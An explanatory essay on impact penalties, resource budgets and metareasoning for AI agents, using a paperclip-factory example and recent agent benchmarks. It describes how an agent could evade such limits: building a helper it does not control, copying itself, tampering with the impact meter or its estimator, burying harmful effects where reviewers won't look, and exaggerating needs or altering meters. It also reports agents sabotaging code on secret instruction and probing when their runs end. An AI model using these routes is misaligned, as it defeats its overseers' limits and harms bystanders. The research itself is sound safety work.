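### Applying the penalty to language-model agents

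An agent built on a language model has no obvious way to calculate how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal. Training it is a separate problem because, as Turner and colleagues write in an appendix to the 2022 paper, having a formula for the motivation they want doesn't mean they know how to give an AI system that motivation.

One example from 2026 avoids both difficulties by keeping only the form of the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati leave the language model as it is and choose among the actions available to it. Several weaker models act as overseers and give each action a score. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for that action and for a cautious default:

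penalty(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, default)|

The main model also rates each action. The system subtracts λ times the penalty from each rating and picks the action with the highest result. After every step, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where the loss measures how badly the action turned out, α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, one full violation raises λ by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays steady when about one step in ten is a violation.

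Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that offer the player rewards for unethical choices. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main model. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 were the overseers, each responsible for one concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The default was whichever action involved the fewest violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

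| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the first two rows are effectively equal. The 15% target cut violations by about 40% without noticeably reducing the reward, and the stricter targets reduced it more. In a second test, on real software problems, the researchers secretly instructed a coding agent to put flaws into some of its work. The method again kept the rate of flawed work close to the target. At a target of 5%, the agent solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 29.0% without a penalty and 12.0% for always choosing the default.

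In the game, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which actions were violations, so the figures depend on that model's judgement. The method also has to observe violations to adjust the weight. Overman and Bayati say it controls the long-run rate of violations and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For example, an agent that drained the river once in 1,000 steps would be well within a 5% target.

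Replacing attainable values with overseers' scores also removes AUP's general protection against an agent acquiring power. AUP penalises an agent that gains control of more machines because it can now achieve more. With overseers' scores, the agent is penalised only if an overseer scores that action differently from the default, and none of the five overseers in the game had the job of watching for gains in power.

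## Whether an impact penalty still binds a capable agent

AUP penalises changes in what an agent itself could achieve, which discourages the agent from gaining power. A capable agent can work out how each plan would affect its penalty, just as it works out how many paperclips the plan would yield. It may then find plans that change the world a great deal but leave its own abilities unchanged.

### A helper the agent doesn't control

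Suppose the owner of the works scores her agent by the clips that result from its plan, whoever makes them, and uses the same two auxiliary goals as before. AUP penalises the agent for taking over the workshop next door, but the agent could build a helper to do it instead:

| Plan | Clips | Storing wire | Packing orders | Mean change | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
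| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over the workshop | 3 | 16 | 18 | 7 | −0.5 | −18 |
| Build a helper that takes it over and obeys the agent | 3 | 16 | 18 | 7 | −0.5 | −18 |
| Build a helper that takes it over and ignores the agent | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The neighbour loses the workshop under each of the last three plans. But the last plan incurs no penalty at any weight, because its helper ignores the agent and so doesn't make the agent any better at storing wire or packing orders.

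Armstrong (2020) analysed this trick on a grid in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. His agent scores when a robot reaches a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is for a robot to reach a red button, which is eight turns away at the start. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. Taking that route would make the agent better able to press the red button, so under a heavy penalty it takes a long detour. It can avoid both the detour and the penalty by building a second robot from nearby parts and sending that down the short route, while it stays eight turns from the red button.

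The trick works only against a measure that depends on what the agent itself can do, which Naiff and Goel call an indexical measure. The agent also has to give up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the agent could shout "go south" as it passed the red button, and the helper would press it on the next turn, so the agent's measured ability would rise.

The agent must also avoid a penalty for building the helper, which is easy with a stepwise baseline. It programs the helper to stay still for two turns and then follow whatever plan the agent prefers. During those two turns, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before. After that, the agent does nothing forever, and its penalty is zero because doing nothing is the baseline.

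A baseline of inaction from the start still restricts the helper somewhat. It can walk past the red button but can't step on it, because that would raise the agent's expected score on the auxiliary goal. Armstrong describes this as a change from limiting the agent's power to limiting what actually happens. At the works, the helper could drain the river, or do anything else that didn't affect the agent's prospects of storing wire and packing orders.

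A penalty on losses holds up better. In one version of the grid, the helper has no legs, so the agent has to give the helper its own legs. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty unless the helper obeys it. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP much more than relative reachability, which never limited gains in power. Naiff and Goel add that such gains can defeat relative reachability indirectly, because a very powerful agent has so many possible actions that it can do drastic things and still keep its options open.

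AUP counts losses as well as gains, so the helper has to keep the agent's abilities constant. Armstrong suggests a helper that has the only pair of legs and would press the red button if ordered to, but always stays as many turns away from it as the agent was at the start. He similarly argues in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that a promise the agent could call on but never does is enough to control the penalty.

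With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to keep many abilities constant at once. Building it also takes resources. If its parts filled some of the storeroom, for example, the helper would have to put up a shelf to compensate. Armstrong replies that the penalty only has to be lower than it would be if the agent did the job itself, not zero, and that a highly intelligent agent would find ways to do this that he can't. He considers the result general, but his worked cases have a single auxiliary goal, so it is hard to judge how difficult the trick would be with a hundred goals.

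The designer could try to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but she would need a definition of a helper. Armstrong asks what distinguishes a robot programmed to go straight past the red button from a boulder rolling past it. Neither can turn towards the button, the robot because of its program and the boulder because of its momentum. A commenter on his post considered removing the comparison with inaction from AUP's formula and found that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from helpers.

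The agent may not even need a helper. It can restrict its own future actions, for instance by making itself unable to turn while walking, and then walk past the red button without ever being able to press it. Naiff and Goel point out that it could also persuade a person to do the work.

In 2020, Turner proposed his own fix, which was to use the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal and penalise only gains in its ability to achieve that goal. Building a helper raises the number of clips the agent can expect, so the penalty applies. Ordinary production doesn't raise it, because the agent could already have made those clips. Other researchers objected that such an agent might go straight from doing nothing to taking over as the penalty weight fell. It would also have no reason to spare a vase or a river, since destroying them doesn't make it better at producing clips.

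Measures that describe the world directly, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables, avoid the problem. If the river falls by two metres, the variables change by the same amount whether the agent or its helper pumped the water.

### When another agent would have done it anyway

Those measures still need a baseline, and a second agent can change it. Suppose the owner installs two agents to share the work of draining the river, and tells each to do the whole job if the other stops. The plan has an impact of 20 points, but each agent calculates that the river would fall just as far without it, so its own impact is zero. Armstrong was the first to notice this problem.

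The obvious remedy is to measure impact against a baseline in which both agents are off. Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme for deflecting an asteroid does this by having each agent consider only what would happen if the other were off. The remedy works if the owner installed both agents and knows about them.

But an agent might build its own backup. In the first month, the two together do exactly what the agent would have done alone, so the backup adds nothing to the measured impact. From the second month, each agent's baseline includes the other doing the work. The designer could require the agent to count a backup's effect on later penalties when deciding whether to build one. The agent would then minimise its impact across all its future tasks, which creates new incentives. It might steer the owner towards requests that disturb less, or set up a system to control the weather so that its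 later actions don't change the weather.

### Small effects that add up

Now suppose 200 factories along the river each run a low-impact agent whose cooling system lowers the water by one centimetre. Together they lower it from three metres to one.

If the penalty is proportional to the fall, each agent is penalised for its share, and the outcome is no worse than if one agent had taken the whole two-metre fall into account. But the harm is rarely proportional to the fall, because the last few centimetres do far more damage than the first. A measure that ignores changes too small to notice is worse still, because no agent incurs any penalty.

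Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact agents could have a large combined impact, and suggest making each agent indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This should stop an agent from relying on the others to complete a harmful scheme. But it wouldn't save the river, because an agent that disregards the other 199 treats its own centimetre as the first. They call their suggestion a patch, and warn that people may run out of objections, and so stop patching, before the design is safe.

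Someone other than the agents could set a limit on their total impact and divide it among them. If the district allowed the river to fall by one metre, each factory would get half a centimetre. This requires an accurate count of the agents, and an agent that could copy itself would have a reason to, because each copy would get another half centimetre.

### Changing the estimator

In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the agent makes the predictions that determine its own penalty, so they ask what would happen if it altered the part of its program that estimates probabilities.

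Whether an impact penalty still binds a capable agent depends on how the designer defines the penalty. Suppose the owner sets it at twice the reading of an impact meter, a program on a computer in her office. The river plan yields 15.4 million clips and gives a reading of 20, so it scores −24.6. If the agent first replaces the program with one that always prints zero, the same plan scores 15.4.

Suppose she instead penalises the change in the world that the agent predicts when it chooses a plan. The agent predicts that the river will fall just as far if it breaks the meter first. Tampering and then draining the river still scores −24.6, so the agent has no reason to tamper. This is why one might expect an agent committed to low impact to keep that commitment when it modifies itself.

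Armstrong and Levinstein don't find the argument fully reassuring, because it may not be clear which of the two definitions a real program contains. Even if the designer has defined the estimator properly, another part of the program may prepare its inputs, and an agent could lower its penalty by changing that part. They also point out that the penalty isn't a utility function, and cite Omohundro's argument that an agent will try to change any other kind of goal if it can.

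Naiff and Goel think an agent would be more tempted to tamper with its own model of the world than with a reward signal. An agent that falsely believes the river is safe can produce more real paperclips, whereas one that fakes its reward gets only the signal. But an agent with false beliefs about water will also plan its cooling badly, so the tampering benefits it only if the error affects the penalty and nothing else.

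### A richer model of the world

An agent can also escape its penalty without tampering, simply by learning more. Suppose the owner tracks 100 variables and counts how many of them the agent affects, compared with a world where it was never switched on. In training, the agent has a crude model in which most actions affect only a few things. Later it learns enough physics to see that everything it does affects everything else slightly, since even an idle computer warms the air. The scores, in millions with μ = 2, are:

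| Plan | Variables affected, crude model | Score | Variables affected, richer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | −200 |
| Usual wire | 1 | 8.0 | 100 | −190.0 |
| District's wire | 5 | 3.2 | 100 | −186.8 |
| District's wire and river cooling | 20 | −24.6 | 100 | −184.6 |

With the crude model, the agent uses the usual wire, but with the richer one every plan gets the same penalty, so the agent drains the river as if it had no penalty. The owner's tests would not have revealed this, and by the time it happened the agent might be too capable for her to switch off.

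She could avoid this failure by measuring the size of each change instead of counting variables. But an agent with a better model may also discover possibilities it had never considered. If it finds a one-in-a-billion chance of an effect that carries a trillion-point penalty, the expected penalty rises by 1,000 points, 50 times as much as for draining the river. The agent might then spend all its effort on making remote disasters slightly less likely. To prevent this, the penalty for an outcome must not grow faster than the outcome's probability shrinks.

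Naiff and Goel warn more generally that a measure may match people's idea of low impact under one model of the world but stop matching it under a better one. Similarly, someone who loses their religious faith may stop regarding private blasphemy as a momentous act.

Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme example of how a learned idea of low impact can fit one situation and fail in another. An agent learns what low impact means from cases where a second agent is off, then has to apply this when the second agent is on. The rule "nothing happens if the second agent is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits every case the first agent learned from. People can see that the rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such rules formally.

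One response is to improve the penalty's features. Krakovna told AXRP that the description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. It should distinguish a green vase from a red one if someone prefers green, but it can leave out the positions of the vase's molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable features, though she hadn't tried this. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact once the agent already has a good model of the world. Training the classifier needn't change that model, but the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

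### Can a measure without values be both safe and useful?

Choosing the features means deciding what matters, which designers had hoped to avoid. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that an impact measure can't easily be objective, safe and useful at once. He called a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophe, and useful if the agent can still do worthwhile things.

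An impact measure that contains no information about human values must either forbid a program that people want or permit one that they would consider disastrous. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, is an example. If people had valued human supremacy at board games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. It would still have played exactly the same moves, so the measure would have given it the same score.

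This shows that no such measure could be right for every possible set of values. A defender can reply that the measure only has to suit values roughly like ours, and that the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, would be disastrous under almost any such values. Shah presented his claim as an expectation, not a proof.

The reply lowers the standard from preventing harm to preventing catastrophe. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started, the AI safety writer Wei Dai objected that an agent safe only in this sense can't be given ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it might still do harm short of a catastrophe. Dai argued that only a task that reduces some greater danger would justify that risk.

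In the same discussion, Krakovna worried mainly that irrelevant facts would dominate an impact measure that took no account of values. Random auxiliary goals worked in small grids, but in the real world most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting the agent to what people can perceive would exclude the molecules, but it would also stop the agent from detecting a poisonous gas.

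She doesn't think this is fatal, since she would accept a measure that contains some information about values. She cites RLSP, a method that infers what people care about from the state the world is in when the agent arrives. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been avoiding it. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suspects that the measure would need about as much human input as learning values directly, so designers could do that instead. He says this is only an impression.

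Naiff and Goel give several reasons to think that impact is easier to learn. The measure has to be accurate only for small impacts, because for large ones it just has to steer the agent back. It can safely overestimate an action's impact. It can also track things that people don't value for their own sake, such as the moon, whose disappearance would affect almost everything they do value.

People may also agree more about impact than about values. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was momentous. Where people disagree, the designer could use the highest impact rating anyone gives. This is cautious, but among a million people someone will probably object strongly to any plan, including the usual wire order.

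Lindner and colleagues suggest using a rough measure to choose what people review. This leaves the value judgements to the reviewers, but it depends on how much they can check. Suppose ten reviewers can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If one large change in a hundred matters, they will find about four that do, but they won't reach the 1,000th item on the list that day. A capable agent that needs their approval also has a reason to prefer plans whose worst effects are far down the list.

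Krakovna fears that if her research produced an impact measure that seemed to work, it would give people a false sense of security. They might deploy a powerful system with the measure and leave out safeguards that would have worked better. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies less on the penalty. It combines five objectives in strict order of priority: deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, a version of AUP, and the task. He claims guarantees for this design in a formal model of an agent with an off switch, including cases where the agent can't observe everything.

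Some researchers value work on impact measures mainly for what it teaches. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger doubts that impact measures will solve the problem of specifying the right goal or getting a system to adopt it. But he thinks a better understanding of impact could help researchers check that the optimising part of a model doesn't favour some goals over others.

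### Users who want large effects

Even a penalty with no loopholes would protect the river only if people used it. Turner lists this among his own reasons for doubt in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Competition encourages people to skip safety precautions, especially those that take extra computing or time to implement. Training also takes longer if the designer has to start with a very cautious agent and slowly make it less cautious.

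The penalty also reduces output. With a suitable penalty weight, the owner's agent uses the usual wire and makes 10 million paperclips. A rival's agent with no penalty drains the river and makes 15.4 million, 54% more. If customers choose the rival's cheaper clips, the owner's factory may close, and the river still falls to one metre.

This objection is weaker when nobody needs a large effect. A developer could apply the penalty to an experimental system during testing and remove it before release, or keep it on an agent with one limited job. But many people would want an agent for the large effects it could have, such as curing a disease or making a company the biggest in its field.

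Naiff and Goel suggest restricting only actions that have a high impact and a low or very uncertain value. An agent might then cure cancer but not restrain someone it predicts might commit a crime. This would make a cautious agent more attractive to users, but the agent has to estimate an action's value well enough to know when a large effect is worthwhile. An agent that measures value in paperclips would decide that draining the river was worthwhile.

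## How an agent can weigh its own use of resources against its goal

An impact penalty requires a description of the world outside the works. The owner can measure what goes into a plan much more easily, because meters and invoices already record the electricity, wire, money and working hours that her agent uses. Suppose the three plans need these amounts of electricity, in megawatt-hours (MWh, and again invented):

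| Plan | Expected paperclips | Electricity | Extra paperclips per extra MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wire | 10.0 million | 100 MWh | 100,000 |
| District's wire | 13.2 million | 150 MWh | 64,000 |
| District's wire and river cooling | 15.4 million | 250 MWh | 22,000 |

She could set a hard limit on the energy the agent may use. A limit of 200 MWh would rule out the river plan, so the agent would buy the district's wire. Or she could subtract a penalty from the score for every MWh used. With a penalty of 50,000 paperclips per MWh, the usual wire would score 5.0 million, the district's wire 5.7 million and the river plan 2.9 million, so the agent would again buy the district's wire. At 80,000 per MWh, it would keep to the usual wire.

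A budget caps how much of a resource the agent can use, even when using more would help it reach its goal. Below that cap, the agent has no reason to use less. If it has 50 MWh left at the end of the month, it may use it all on recounts that are worth almost nothing. A budget also covers only what the owner counts, so the agent could stay within its electricity budget by running the pumps on diesel.

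A penalty on each unit of a resource gives the agent a reason to save every unit, but it doesn't limit total use. Suppose the owner subtracts 30,000 paperclips from the agent's score for each MWh it uses, which is enough to keep it from draining the river. If new machines then double the output from each MWh, draining the river scores highest and the agent does it. The budget of 200 MWh would still have prevented this.

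The agent could also judge whether its means are proportionate to the end. Suppose a customer has ordered a million paperclips, and the agent is 100 short on the afternoon before delivery. It could hire a van for $300 to fetch more wire, and a budget of $5,000 would allow this. Deducting the expense from the agent's score wouldn't prevent it either. If the agent scores 1 for a complete order and 0 otherwise, and the owner values the order at $10,000, the van lowers its score by only 0.03. But the missing paperclips are worth about a dollar, so a sensible manager would phone the customer and offer to send them next week.

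This kind of judgement can cover unmetered resources and badly worded goals. But it is the hardest limit to check, because people disagree about what is proportionate. The agent also needs some idea of what the task is worth to people, and an objective such as maximising the number of paperclips doesn't include that information.

### When further thought is worth its cost

Computing time is a resource as well, and an agent has to decide how much of it to use before it knows what it will find. Reasoning about how to reason is called metareasoning. In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it that treats each computation as an action with a cost and a possible benefit. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their central definition. For a computation c and an agent with beliefs b, the value of computation is

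VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

where the agent does c and then continues to compute in the best way. It always does the computation with the highest value. When none has a value above zero, it stops thinking and carries out the best plan it has.

Suppose an hour of planning has a 20% chance of improving a plan by 10 units, so the expected improvement is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the hour costs 3 units, its net value is −1, and an agent that plans only when the net value is positive stops. Now suppose other people pay for most of the electricity and the agent counts only 0.5 units of the cost. It calculates a net value of 1.5, so it keeps planning. On average, the agent gains 1.5 units and the others lose 2.5, a combined loss of 1 unit. The agent follows its rule correctly in both cases, but the rule can lead to a harmful decision when the agent leaves out costs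 that others pay.

Cassel's rule for when to stop looking for overlooked goals has the same form, as does the penalty that kept the agent from recounting its million paperclips for ever. To set that penalty, the owner can divide the cost of a recount by the value of success. If the order is worth $10,000 and a recount uses $10 of electricity and labour, the penalty is 0.001 per recount on the agent's scale. She should also include the recount's cost to her neighbours.

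In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) says an agent shouldn't compute when the loss from the time spent would outweigh the gain, or when the result can't change what the agent does. The second case applies if, for example, the agent is unsure whether the river plan would yield 15 million paperclips or 16 million, but would choose the plan either way. It would gain nothing by finding out, even if the computation used no resources.

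The usual mathematical model assumes that computations have no effects outside the agent, apart from their cost. This is reasonable for a chess program, but less so for a factory whose computers draw cooling water from a river. In that case, the agent's designer has to include the damage to the river in the cost, or the agent will ignore it.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation itself takes computation. The agent could first calculate whether that calculation is worth doing, then whether the new calculation is worth doing, and so on without end.

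*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) examines how an agent should divide limited resources between metareasoning, or thinking about how to solve a problem, and carrying out the solution. Metareasoning can greatly improve the solution, but it leaves fewer resources for carrying it out.

An agent usually cannot find the best possible division of its resources. Choosing among ten computations at each of six steps already gives a million sequences to compare. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald recognised that the optimal solution was intractable, but that some metareasoning can be better than either extreme.

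A common shortcut is to estimate a computation's myopic value, which is what it would be worth if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) emphasises that this can differ from the value of the later computations it makes possible. Suppose the agent could spend an hour collecting prices, which improves no plan by itself, and then an hour comparing them, which has a 50% chance of improving the plan by 10 units. Each hour uses resources worth 1 unit. Together the two hours are worth 5 − 2 = 3 units, but the myopic value of the first hour is −1, so an agent that considers only myopic value never starts collecting prices.

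Such a shortcut ends the regress because the agent applies it without asking whether to. The agent will sometimes make mistakes, but there is a limit to how much thought it should spend on avoiding them. In the earlier example, its worst mistake is to plan for an hour that was worth −1, so the decision about that hour is worth at most 1 unit of thought. Stopping too soon is also better for the river than stopping too late, since the main result is fewer paperclips.

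### The hidden price in a budget

Budgets and prices are closely related. Let f(x) be the number of paperclips from plan x, r(x) the electricity it uses and B the budget. The agent solves a problem in constrained optimisation:

maximise f(x) subject to r(x) ≤ B

Let V(B) be the best result the agent can get with a resource budget of B. The shadow price, λ, is the gain in V from one more unit of budget, or dV/dB where V is smooth. The standard method is to find the plan x that maximises f(x) − λ × (r(x) − B), where f(x) measures how well the plan achieves the goal and r(x) is the amount of resources it uses. This subtracts λ from the plan's score for each unit it uses.

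If the agent at the works can change plans partway through the month, the results are:

| Electricity budget | Most paperclips | Shadow price of 1 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 80 MWh | 8.0 million | 100,000 paperclips |
| 120 MWh | 11.3 million | 64,000 paperclips |
| 200 MWh | 14.3 million | 22,000 paperclips |
| 300 MWh | 15.4 million | 0 |

(With 200 MWh, it now uses river cooling for half the month, which the owner could have prevented with a budget of 150.)

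A budget binds when the agent would use more if it could. At 120 MWh, another MWh is worth 64,000 paperclips (its shadow price), so a maximiser has an incentive to do anything that gets it another MWh by giving up fewer paperclips than that. It might make a good case to the owner for a larger budget, but it might also exaggerate its needs, run a cable from the workshop next door or alter the meter. Tightening the budget strengthens this incentive because it raises the shadow price. At 300 MWh the agent has no reason to want more, only because it already has enough energy to drain the river all month.

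An agent that incurs a penalty for each MWh it uses has no such interest in a larger allowance, since it already uses as much as it considers worth the penalty. It does have an interest in a lower penalty. If it uses 150 MWh, it gains 150,000 paperclips when the penalty falls by 1,000 paperclips per MWh.

The owner could use both a penalty and a budget. If she deducts 70,000 paperclips from the agent's score for each MWh it uses and also sets a budget of 120 MWh, the agent uses 100 MWh and gains nothing from a higher limit. The budget then serves only as a safeguard in case she has set the penalty too low. A fixed target has a similar effect. An agent that needs only 10 million paperclips can make them with 100 MWh, and more electricity would make it only slightly more certain of reaching the target.

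Some evidence suggests that real agents look into their own limits. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a public investigation into agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. The investigators believed the agents came from internal runs at OpenAI. An agent would need this information to try to run for longer, but the evidence doesn't show that these agents tried to.

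### Tracking calls, money and time

An agent built on a language model may not calculate a shadow price, or even notice its budget. Researchers have tested this by giving such agents limited amounts of various resources.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. The aim was the highest accuracy within a maximum number of calls to each tool. In one version, the agent received a running count of the calls it had used and had left, with an instruction to make the best use of them. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results on one set of questions were:

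| Agent | Maximum calls per tool | Correct | Average searches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| No count | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| No count | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With count | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Given 100 searches, the agent without a count used about 14 and stopped, either because it believed it had an answer or because it was stuck. With the count and a limit of 100, accuracy rose by 2.0 points to 14.6%, a gain somewhat larger than the variation between runs (about 1.2 points). The count helped the agent use its searches well but did not lead it to leave searches unused, which the instruction discouraged.

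*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines a price with a budget. If C is the total cost of the agent's actions and R is the reward for a correct answer, a correct answer scores R − λC and a failure scores −λC, where λ is a price the designer chooses, not the shadow price. Exceeding the budget scores minus infinity. An agent that took this penalty literally would give up on every task that carried any risk of overspending, however small.

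Wu and colleagues wrote 304 tasks in which each action had a price. Searching local files cost 18 units, a web search 70, and a "deep research" tool 260. Some questions needed the expensive tool, while a cheap search was enough for others. Three models using these tools met all the requirements on only 3.9% to 24.0% of tasks. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Anthropic's Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, never using deep research on the 115 questions that needed it. On 45 of those, it reported that it had too little evidence. When its budget was raised from below the cost of deep research to above it, its use of the tool rose from 0% to only 3%.

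The overall success rate can hide such mistakes. Two simple scripts that always bought the expensive help, which let them read the correct answer, succeeded on 76% and 73% of all tasks, but on 12% and 0% of the tasks that called for saving.

Prices influence models but do not necessarily keep them within a budget. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models called a tool less often as each call became more expensive, yet they systematically overspent, and two of them often did so even when a call cost more than $50.

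Money was the scarce resource in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each agent began with $500, paid $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine, and tried to finish with the highest net worth it could. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who tried it once, but its worst run ended at $476. In its best run, the model kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage. It had little reason not to, because the score counted unsold stock at the price the agent had paid. In a much worse run, the model decided to close the business, found that the daily fee continued, and tried to contact the FBI. The models tested are now old, and a later version of the test lasts a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026).

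Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested control of time with more recent models on 222 tasks, including coding, research and computer use. They asked each agent to work for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and timed it from outside. In separate runs, the agents first forecast how long they would take and then worked without any requested time. A miss of 2× in the table means twice or half the right time:

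| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Forecasts that were too long | Typical forecast miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2× | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8× | 83% | 3.8× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9× | 63% | 2.6× |

When the researchers asked the agents to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, which may be better for someone who wants an agent to stop when it has finished. Among 158 of Astra's runs that the researchers could classify, the agent rechecked earlier work near the end in 74, and in 14 it apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. Asking for the longest time gave the same score as asking for the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks.

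Astra was asked to keep working, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would respect a limit that kept it from reaching its goal. It does show that some agents can now control their time closely, at least when they can see a clock. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated against a real deadline, and reminders of the time changed the outcomes. Agents that were told only the total time at the start evidently couldn't keep track of it.

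### Forecasting costs and success

To calculate the value of further work, an agent needs to know what resources the work will use and how likely it is to help, but language models are poor at estimating either.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests for the solutions. Token use could differ thirtyfold between runs of the same problem. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the models more often went back to view and edit the same files. Every model underestimated its own token use, and forecasts correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that they all solved, with a difference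 of under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and around two million for Kimi K2.

Models can still misjudge how much more they will need once the work is under way. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own run up to a certain step and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that required searching, software problems, and managing a warehouse with limits on money, time and space. Every model's forecasts were more often too low than too high on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, in the warehouse task, where the true figure fell inside its range 50% of the time. On runs that were going to fail, the models still said success was possible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget.

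Even these late warnings would be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run at the first warning of "impossible" would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how such forecasts affect decisions. They offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose contracts so that the model could complete about half, which meant that accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Every model overestimated its chances. After seeing its own failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly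 changed and earned roughly nothing.

The models' choices were still consistent with maximising expected utility, given their inflated estimates. The agent that was considering an hour's planning could make the same mistake. If it puts the chance of an improvement at 40% when the true chance is 20%, it expects a gain of 4 units for a loss of 3, so it continues and loses 1 unit on average.

Errors about time are mostly in the opposite direction. Besides the forecasts in the table above, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks by four to seven times, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. An agent that makes both kinds of error may skip a quick check because it expects the check to take too long, yet continue a hopeless search because it expects the search to use few resources and succeed. Making the agent more cautious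 about everything therefore can't correct its forecasts.

### Stopping when more work isn't worth it

Coding agents are a practical example of over-verification because they can run tests on their own work. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models and checked the unfinished solutions against hidden tests. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one agent program and 66% in another. In the first program, at least 80% of the time, the model submitted the solution it already had when its tests first passed.

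The extra work sometimes helped. How much it helped depends on how often the agent goes on to change its solution and how many more of those changes repair it than break it. Stopping early lowered the success rate by 0.3 percentage points in the first program, where the model later changed its solution in 10% of the stopped runs, and by 2.8 points in the second, where it did so in 40%. Stopping early helped one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it broke more solutions than it repaired.

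Yang and colleagues then tried a rule that ends a run once the same solution has passed the agent's tests twice. On 386 new runs, it cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage points, although the sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. If those figures are accurate, the rule is worthwhile when a solved problem is worth less than 23 times the cost of a run. The owner of a hobby website might use the rule, but the operator of an electricity grid should let the agent continue.

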